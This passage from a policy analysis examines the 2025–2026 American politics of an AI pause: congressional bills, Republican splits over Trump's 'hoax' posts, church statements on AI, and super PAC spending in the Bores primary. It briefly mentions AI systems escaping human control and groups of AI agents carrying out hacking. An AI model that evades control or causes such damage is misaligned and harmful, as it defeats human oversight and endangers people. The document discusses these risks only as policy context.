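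The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a Department of Energy program to test the most advanced AI systems for catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would require testing but let training continue in the meantime. The department would also have to give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

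A year later the bill still hadn't reached a vote, and in September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders asking for one. They argued that recent hacking by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' power to do damage, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley was less combative with reporters, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). This framing let a Republican support the bill without accusing Trump of neglect.

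By then Hawley was also investigating what he called AI's "existential risk". At a hearing on rogue AI at the end of September, he called for companies to be liable for harm their models cause, and Democrats praised him. According to Politico's account, summarized in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), this revived alliances on technology that had weakened after he voted against certifying the 2020 election. An inquiry lets senators question witnesses and put evidence on the record, and this one meant that a Republican senator was publicly raising the fear of extinction. But liability would make companies pay only after harm had happened, so it would do little about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

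Another cross-party bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, went further in one respect. It would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. This is nearly the reverse of a pause, since the government could stop a model already in use but a company would still be free to train the next one.

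### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

The bill most likely to pass in 2026 came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, with Cruz also involved. It built on an AI accountability bill the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. It would require developers of the most powerful models to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm, according to KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026).

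Negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that one option would impose a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also let the government block an unsafe model and would override state AI laws. A power to block models would make the bill much stronger than a reporting rule, but it would still apply to one model at a time, and a model that satisfied the government could go ahead.

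The bill had advantages that Hawley's lacked, because Thune controlled which bills reached the Senate floor and Cruz's committee would have to approve it, but it still stalled. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said on September 29 that he was frustrated that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not in the talks. She wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

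The bill therefore faced opposition from both sides, as compromises that trade safety rules for preemption usually do. People who want strong rules object to losing state laws, and people who want few rules object to the new federal duties. A pause avoids the first objection only because nobody has proposed giving up state laws in exchange for one.

### Alliances outside Congress

People who didn't have to write a law found it easier to agree on a stronger demand. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Signing it was therefore a bigger commitment than signing the 2023 extinction statement.

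The signatories came from a wider range of American politics than the supporters of any AI bill had. The first to sign included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bannon, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did Prince Harry, Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and several religious figures.

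The best-known political figures who signed the statement were all out of office, however, so they offered audiences and respectability but no legislative votes. The statement also left the hardest questions open: who would decide that a system was approaching superintelligence, how a government would find out, and what to do if China carried on. Bannon and Rice could both sign it without agreeing on the answers.

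The institute also organized the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026, where Bannon spoke after Bernie Sanders. The speakers agreed that AI needed stronger safeguards and that AI companies had too much power. "Regulating AI is not a progressive issue. It is not a conservative issue," Sanders said, and he blamed both parties for leaving Congress "asleep at the wheel". He asked AI executives to stop funding super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, to attack candidates who wanted strict rules. Curi reported that Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore".

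They disagreed about what to do next. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off. Sanders was also about to introduce his ban on superintelligence with Greg Casar of Texas. Trahan, who spoke at the same event, presented her disclosure bill with Obernolte, which she said should "just be the start". Members of Congress would have to choose between the two bills, one of which would suspend the state laws that Bannon had fought to save.

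Shared hostility to the AI companies is a weaker basis for a coalition than it looks, because measures that would not stop frontier training could satisfy many of its members. Someone who objects mainly to oligarchs could be satisfied by breaking up OpenAI, and someone who objects mainly to Chinese theft could be satisfied by export controls. Of these joint efforts, only the *Statement on Superintelligence* clearly asked for a halt.

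### Republicans and the "hoax"

On September 14, the day before the assembly, Trump responded to AI executives who had just called for slower development by writing that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had grouped the subject with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and had accused Democrats of stirring up panic. A Republican who took the risk seriously now had to contradict the president on an issue he treated as a personal attack.

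More than a dozen Republican lawmakers disagreed with Trump when the cable channel MS NOW asked them about the posts. The channel called this "an unusually broad break with Trump", according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Ralph Norman of South Carolina, normally loyal to Trump, didn't think the concerns were a hoax. Tillis, who had cast the lone vote for the moratorium a year earlier, said, "It's not a hoax." Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey warned against being "cavalier", and John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "The Terminator risk", in which AI becomes something like an independent species that no longer works for people.

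Rogers went furthest on policy. Basu reported that an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had convinced Rogers that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers was a Trump ally in a swing state and presumably thought the position would help him, or at least not hurt him. He didn't say how long the slowdown should last or who should enforce it.

Tillis still wanted the industry to start by regulating itself, with Congress perhaps writing some of its rules into law later. The dozen or so were a small minority of the about 270 Republicans in Congress, though MS NOW didn't poll them all. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found that other Republicans dismissed the warnings as a money grab and trusted AI itself more than the largest companies building it. The populists' distrust of these companies worked against a pause. If big technology companies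 always lie to enrich themselves, their warnings of catastrophe may be a trick to burden smaller competitors, as some of Trump's investor allies argued.

Some conservatives were suspicious of the White House's position. Nicastro (2026) complained in the *American Conservative* article *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that Trump's supporters had settled on beating China as their "master rationale" and were blaming all doubts about AI on effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement with many followers in AI safety.

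Trump called AI risks a "hoax," but he objected more narrowly to a law that would oblige him or his successors to stop a model. He was willing to stop one on his own authority. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he boasted his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. He also claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

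### Votes, bills and costs

By the end of September 2026, Republicans in Congress had voted on AI mostly when the issue was state powers or electricity. They had helped to remove the moratorium, and in the week of the "hoax" posts the House passed a bill on the cost of powering data centers. Neither vote concerned frontier training. Hawley, Blackburn, Obernolte and Moran had all sponsored or cosponsored AI bills, but none of these would impose a pause. Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a day after Trump's posts, according to several who were there.

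The lawmakers who contradicted Trump also did so when it carried little electoral risk, whether or not they chose the timing. Nearly all of the year's primaries were over, so Trump could not back a challenger against them until 2028. Hawley and Cramer had won six-year terms in 2024 and would next face voters after he had left office. Tillis was retiring, and his case shows the risk of opposing Trump on something he cared about more. In June 2025, Tillis opposed the tax and spending bill, Trump threatened to support a primary challenger, and Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again.

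Speaking up about AI may even have been a political advantage. Jason Roe, a Republican strategist, told Politico that politicians who took up the issue would probably reach voters outside their own party. If he is right, more Republicans may take it up even if the White House does not change its position. But the wish to reach more voters would also give them a reason to choose popular measures on children and electricity bills over a halt that Trump would denounce.

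Trump could also veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat in the Congress of 2025 and 2026 voted to override, at least 20 Republican senators and about 75 Republican House members would have had to join them. In September 2026, far fewer Republicans than that were willing to dispute the word "hoax", and most of those who were had not endorsed even a temporary halt.

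## Popes, bishops and evangelicals on AI, 2019 to 2026

Church leaders are promising elite allies for an AI pause. Trump can't threaten a pope or a bishop with a primary challenger, as he can a Republican senator, and church leaders speak every week to people whom AI safety groups seldom meet, many of them Republican voters. Catholic and evangelical leaders have published a great deal about AI since 2019, but nearly all of it asks for less than a pause, and one group of evangelicals told Trump that they didn't want AI to slow down.

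### What the Vatican has asked for

The Vatican first approached technology companies. In February 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the United Nations food agency. They promised to make AI transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. *A Christian Ethic for AI?* (Smeltzer, 2022) describes the Rome Call as an ethical framework for designing and implementing AI. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024, so it probably has the widest religious backing of any text on AI. It is also among the weakest, because the signers accepted no legal duty and did not agree to build less AI.

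In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis urged countries to adopt a binding treaty regulating how people develop and use AI. That June he told the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that they should ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2025 two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. In a passage on weapons, *Antiqua et Nova* mentioned some researchers' fear of an "existential risk" and said it demanded serious attention. The note concluded that military AI needed the strictest ethical scrutiny, but did not propose stopping AI research.

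Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and told his cardinals two days later that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. His first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, was about AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on workers in the industrial age. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. The USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) traces the Vatican's private talks with technology companies back nearly a decade.

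When Pope Leo called for AI to be "disarmed" in a speech on October 30, 2026, he meant something narrower than a halt. Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* that he wanted humans to keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He encouraged governments meeting in Geneva to take steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, and he asked for international institutions with shared standards and independent oversight. He also said that a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled", which supporters of a pause could quote against every leading AI company. But he spoke of a duty to reject AI's "applications" when necessary, and a government can forbid an application without stopping anyone from training a model.

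Leo may have gone further on other occasions. Wysocki (2026) wrote in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, in the Jesuit magazine *America*, that Leo was talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium", meaning the alarm of September 2026. But talking about a pause is less than asking governments for one, and Leo was cautious when reporters raised the subject on his flight home from France on September 28. According to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026), he told them he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He wanted more "dialogue, study, investigation" so that AI would never be able to destroy humanity.

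Leo also said that the experts' concerns were not "fake news". Two weeks earlier, as Nicastro reported, Trump had blamed them on "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Leo may not have had Trump in mind, but he disagreed with him about the danger. He did not ask for the remedy that Trump opposed.

In his other speeches that summer and autumn, Leo talked more about power than about extinction. He told Catholic legislators in August that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family, according to *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026). These worries resemble Hawley's, and governments could address them without a pause.

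### The American bishops

Six committee chairmen of the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote to Congress in June 2025. Their *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* called for "a regulatory framework informed by ethical principles". Their concerns included children's safety online, lost jobs, unfair screening of applicants for work, loans and immigration, and the energy that data centers use, according to Jersey Catholic. They were firmer on weapons, writing that human control over any weapon system was "essential", as Catholic Review reported.

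Since then, the bishops have mostly kept their focus on work and young people. Archbishop Borys Gudziak wrote about AI and the dignity of workers in the *Labor Day Statement 2025* (Gudziak, 2025), and the bishops' 2026 message mainly addressed the young.

Some Catholic specialists, speaking for themselves, have gone further. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* in 2025. After the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for slower development, Gina Christian interviewed two other specialists in *Experts* (2026). Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a Catholic question-answering system, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a member of the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, thought people should respect the judgment of those closest to the technology. Such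 specialists' support matters because bishops consult them, but they can't commit the Church to a position.

### What evangelicals have asked for

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In April 2019, before the Rome Call, its Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. About 65 evangelical leaders, including the denomination's president, initially endorsed it, according to Christianity Today (2019). They acknowledged "potential risks" if people used AI "without wisdom and care" and offered twelve principles on topics including medicine, war and public policy. Their stated aim was to prepare churches for the technology.

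In 2023 delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI (Baptist Standard, *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*). A former head of the denomination's ethics commission explained in The Christian Post (2023) that such resolutions do not bind individual Baptists or Baptist bodies, but they indicate where most of the denomination stands.

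The evangelical text closest to the pause debate is a letter that 18 pastors and other faith leaders sent to Trump in May 2025. Its organizers were Johnnie Moore, a public relations executive, and Samuel Rodriguez, who leads a large association of Hispanic evangelicals. Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. The signatories wanted useful AI tools, "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The machines they opposed are close to what a superintelligence ban would forbid.

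But they did not ask for a law against such machines. Their first request was for an advisory council to monitor AI, according to NewsBusters' *‘Divine Providence’ Ordained Trump to Guide and Constrain AI, Faith Leaders Say*. They also wrote, "We do not want to see the AI revolution slowing," and hoped it would accelerate "responsibly", as Word FM's *Trump Drafting Executive Order that Could Block State AI Laws* reported. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless published the letter on its site as *Christianity in the Age of AI*. Presumably the institute cared more about the signers' access to Trump than about the disagreement over speed. Supporters and opponents of a pause can both quote the letter, but the line about not slowing AI would make it more useful to a White House official resisting a pause.

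In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders issued another joint text, Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). They advised ministers to be open about using AI, check what it produces, protect church members' private information and never let it replace counseling. They asked nothing of governments or AI companies. Delegates to the denomination's annual meeting that month adopted eleven resolutions on subjects including immigration, assisted suicide and antisemitism, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). None concerned AI policy, although one addressed why churches should meet in person in a digital age.

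The lab leaders' warnings came three months later. Russell Moore, who led the ethics commission when it published the 2019 statement, took them seriously in *Christianity Today*, as his article's title suggests: *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). This is one prominent evangelical's opinion, and Moore has long been at odds with Trump's evangelical supporters.

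The table sorts the main joint and papal texts by the strongest thing that their writers asked for.

| Strongest request | Texts |
|---|---|
| Moral guidance for people who build or use AI | Evangelical statement (2019), Rome Call (2020), Southern Baptist resolution (2023), Brentwood Statement (2026) |
| Government monitoring | Johnnie Moore and Rodriguez's letter (2025) |
| Regulation, with limits on weapons | Francis's messages (2024), the American bishops' letter (2025), Leo's October speech (2026) |
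| A pause or superintelligence ban | None of these; Benanti and a few others support one as individuals |

### What a church can supply

A church can draw a crowd in a small town, which a think tank can't do even if it can draft a bill. Church members meet every week, know one another and already trust the speaker, and they have a hall, a kitchen and a mailing list. Black churches gave the civil rights movement meeting places, money and many of its leaders. A large parish could probably send Congress 100 letters within a week. The Freeze campaign in California had failed to build local networks of that kind.

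Churches also have standing with conservatives that AI safety groups lack. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic convert, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that the Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI. Republicans who repeat a safety group's argument can sound like allies of Silicon Valley philanthropists, a risk they can avoid by quoting the pope on human dignity instead.

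Religious language can also avoid party lines. The American bishops' list of concerns included children and families, which conservatives stress, as well as unfair hiring software and energy use, which Democrats raise more often. A bishop who talks about protecting human life may, at least for a while, keep the AI debate separate from the old disputes over race and business regulation that made some state AI bills partisan.

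The 1983 Catholic bishops' letter on nuclear weapons shows that a White House can take such an ally seriously, but Pope Francis's climate encyclical is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares Leo's encyclical with what Francis did for climate change a decade earlier. For *Cross-pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and her colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Francis's encyclical. People who had heard of it were more divided over climate change, with liberals more concerned and conservatives less. Conservative Catholics who disagreed with the pope tended to doubt his credibility on climate change instead of changing their minds.

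Climate change was already a partisan issue by then, but many Republican voters still worry about AI. A pope may therefore have more influence on AI now than he would after the parties had settled into opposite positions.

### Testing the pope's words on voters

The conservative Institute for Family Studies tested one of Leo's sentences on voters. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read five quotations in random order without being told who had said them.

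| Speaker | What the quotation claimed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" and make systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is installing a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and could make the future "vastly better than the present" | 38% |
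| David Sacks | The United States must cut red tape, help its companies win and have the most AI infrastructure | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, the investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is "a moral obligation" | 32% |

The institute had warned publicly against preemption, but it tried to word the questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry.

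Leo's lead is weak evidence of his influence, because respondents didn't know they were reading a pope. The survey measured how much they liked a sentence, and his was the easiest to accept. Few people would object to engineers exercising moral discernment, and even an executive racing to build superintelligence could agree with the whole quotation. Hawley's 44 percent is more impressive in a way, because a supporter of AI would have to reject his accusation. The quotations also differed in subject, length and tone, so the results can't isolate the effect of religious language.

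A single question about agreement can't show whether anyone was persuaded, because it doesn't measure a change of opinion. Researchers could ask people about a pause after showing one group the pope's words with his name, another the same words without it, and a third nothing. If the named version moved Republicans further toward supporting a pause than the anonymous one, the pope's endorsement would have an effect beyond that of his words. Li's findings on climate suggest that his name could also put some Republicans off.

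Toscano and Stone ran an experiment of this kind on candidates. They randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position and asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for that person. In the states where Trump did best, Republican candidates who supported preemption lost a good deal of support, even among Republican-leaning voters. This is better evidence about elections, though Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain of salt". The experiment covered liability for harm to children, preemption and faster permits for data-center power, but not a pause.

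### Letters, broadcasts and votes

Churches have used their influence on AI law most clearly over preemption. In November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to attach preemption to the defense bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter on it signed by faith leaders. The signers included Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; leaders of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and of Mormon Women for Ethical Government; and several rabbis. A coalition this wide is useful in Congress because few members can dismiss all of it as supporters of the other party.

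Preemption stayed out of the defense bill, but Republicans were already divided, so the letter may not have been the reason. The American bishops' letter of June 2025 came three weeks before the Senate's 99–1 vote, but many others were fighting the moratorium too. The timing suggests at most that religious leaders added some pressure on behalf of a side that was already winning.

Religious media can also bring warnings to people outside the usual audience for AI news. On September 14, 2026, the day Trump called the danger a hoax, the evangelical Christian Broadcasting Network published *'Gambling with Our Lives'*, which reported that AI executives agreed the technology was developing dangerously fast. Viewers who distrust national newspapers could therefore hear of the industry's worry from a source they trusted.

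Pastors have more immediate questions about AI than whether to pause it. The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026) reported a 2026 Lifeway Research study in which 10 percent of Protestant pastors used AI regularly, 32 percent were experimenting with it, and 38 percent avoided or ignored it. Sixty-one percent of Protestant churchgoers worried about AI's influence on Christianity. Campaigners for a pause might build on that worry, but it is about faith and church life, and people can hold it without fearing that AI will escape human control.

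The American bishops seem to be starting with teaching, too. After the encyclical, the president of their conference said its doctrine committee would lead and coordinate its work on AI, according to The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026).

### Christians who want to keep building

Many Christians who take AI seriously don't believe the extinction warnings. In September 2026 the British newspaper Evangelicals Now asked several Christian scientists and ministers about the warnings for its article *AI takeover*. Gavin Merrifield, who heads the group Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that had become cautious just as their share prices looked shaky. John Wyatt thought extinction "overblown" but believed AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Watts called the belief that superintelligence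 is inevitable "a myth". They agreed that simply rejecting AI was the wrong response.

Theology can also make the danger seem less urgent. The Brentwood Statement, written by Southern Baptist leaders, says that God controls the development of AI and that "nothing will be created that surprises Him". Some believers will therefore trust that humanity will survive, while others will think that God expects people to restrain themselves.

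Other Christians see building AI as a duty. Steele Billings is president of Gloo AI, part of a company that makes technology for churches. In Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, he argues that Christians must take part in shaping AI so that it helps people flourish. He could hold this view even if he thought AI was unsafe, because he can argue that if others will build it anyway, Christians should be among the builders. Politicians make a similar argument about China.

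Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir and has long funded Republican candidates, has made the most hostile Christian case against a pause. He gave private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025, and newspapers reported on leaked recordings. Thiel suggested that the Antichrist would gain power by frightening people with the end of the world and promising them safety. He said that in this century such a figure would want to stop science, and he gave Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the type. By this argument, a worldwide pause would itself be dangerous, because only a very powerful global authority could enforce it. Leo, by contrast, asked in his October speech for "effective international institutions" to oversee AI.

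## Legislators who champion restraint and the price they pay, 2024 to 2026

Since August 2025, American legislators who write bills to restrain AI have faced a political fund, backed by AI investors, that is ready to spend heavily against those it considers too strict. In June 2026 its main target, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, lost a primary for Congress. His defeat looked like a warning to other legislators, although his supporters in the AI world had spent more than twice as much on him as his opponents had spent against him.

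### How one race can frighten many legislators

A single-issue super PAC can influence far more legislators than it could afford to attack. It raises a large fund and announces it long before the election. It then spends heavily against one or two critics, preferably in a primary, where few people vote. It also gives smaller sums to dozens of candidates who are going to win anyway, so that it can advertise a high success rate. Other legislators see the critic lose and decide to leave the subject alone.

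The AI investors' network had $31.5 million left at the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), after spending about $8 million against Bores. The remainder would have paid for only three more such campaigns in a House of 435 members, so the method works only if most members think they could be next.

The crypto industry developed this method with a super PAC called Fairshake. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, and much more against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Both lost. Fairshake said of Brown, "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by 11 points, so he might well have lost anyway, but the spending could still deter other legislators if they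 believed it had beaten him. A major bill on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, became law the next year. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) presents the law as a result of the spending, though Trump had also embraced the industry.

### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model and shares a strategist with it. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the new group had $100 million and would support friendly candidates in both parties. Its Democratic arm is Think Big and its Republican arm is American Mission. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the researcher Molly White.

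The network wants one national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued that it was hard to protect people and encourage innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion", as the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

Public First, its rival, started a few months later under two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. It supports state AI laws and opposes preempting them without strong federal rules. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress found a "comprehensive federal approach". The two networks disagree less than their ads suggest, since both favor protections for children.

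Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, in February 2026. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the company had given nothing more by the end of June. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the gift on elections, but a group that receives $20 million for public education can move other donations into campaigns. Public First Action doesn't name its donors, but the super PACs have to. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists individual donors including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, one of the company's leading safety researchers, who gave $400,000. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its business. Carson told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from nonprofits before Anthropic gave anything.

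The two networks are fighting over who should regulate AI and how much companies should have to disclose. Neither asks for a pause, and a legislator whom Public First defends does not necessarily want to stop frontier training.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs a center-left technology trade group, thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. In his view, Leading the Future was telling politicians that it would target anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was telling them that it would support anyone who did (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

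### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores, a computer engineer who once worked for Palantir, led the New York legislature's work on the RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. The act covers "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting duties and penalties before the bill became law. Leading the Future then supported the final law but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

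Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, in October 2025. Leading the Future's founders pledged $10 million to defeat him. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that they had spent $1.1 million on ads and messages against him by February 19, 2026, when Public First's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 to support him. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed more spending for Bores ($5.5 million) than against him ($4.2 million).

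The two networks eventually spent $21.3 million on Bores, most of it to support him, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept. That $21.3 million was 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's congressional primaries. The table adds three groups outside the networks, using figures from WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), ArcaMax, and Campbell and Wuthmann's *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (2026).

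| Group | Main backers | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | Public First Action, AI company employees | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC | An Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee | For Bores | over $1.7 million |
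| A super PAC for Micah Lasher | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Lasher | $10 million |

On June 23 Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores had 35 percent, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was third with 11 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). The groups supporting Bores had spent more than $400 for each vote he received.

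### Why Bores lost

Bores lost by about four points, though he should have beaten Leading the Future easily if money alone decided the race. The group's attacks may be why he lost, but there are several other explanations.

Lasher was the favorite. *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat* (Strauss, 2026) describes him as the preferred heir of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman who has represented the Upper West Side since 1992. Lasher had worked for Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg, and all three backed him. With their support and $10 million from Bloomberg, he could have won a crowded primary without help from AI investors.

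The $8 million spent attacking Bores may even have helped him by making him better known. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin supported Bores, and $18 million of friendly advertising would also raise a little-known candidate's numbers.

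His supporters' money may also have hurt him. Leading the Future called him the only candidate who was "bought and paid for", and his rivals made similar attacks. Schlossberg told him he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Lasher told the two companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from "either of you", which suggests he thought voters disliked both.

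Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a data-center moratorium, so the primary wasn't a vote on AI rules either. "We win either way," Carson said of Lasher before the vote. Some of the attack ads were about other subjects. In *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a Bores supporter complained that the ads criticized his work for Palantir and avoided AI safety because Leading the Future's position on it was so unpopular. This is a little unfair, since an early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". But the network took the same approach in Texas, where it promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" in an ad that never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

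Voters can't learn much about AI from ads that avoid the subject, but other politicians know who paid for the ads and why. They could conclude from New York that writing an AI bill is riskier than supporting one, since Lasher co-sponsored the law Bores wrote and the industry left Lasher alone. A cautious legislator might therefore co-sponsor other people's bills but never write one, which would be a problem for any movement that needs new laws.

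Bores had help from wealthy donors but not from his party. The governor and the retiring congressman supported his opponent, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. Parties often stay out of open primaries, so the lack of party help is weak evidence of how Democrats would treat a sitting member under attack. Public First could not easily spend as much on another candidate. The $13.2 million it spent on Bores was more than half of its super PACs' total spending through late October, while attacks on him made up only 22 percent of Leading the Future's spending.

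### Champions who were left alone, and some who won

Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047 and SB 53, had done at least as much as Bores to provoke the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, the milder bill, which includes protections for employees who reveal dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The following month Wiener entered the race for the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi then held.

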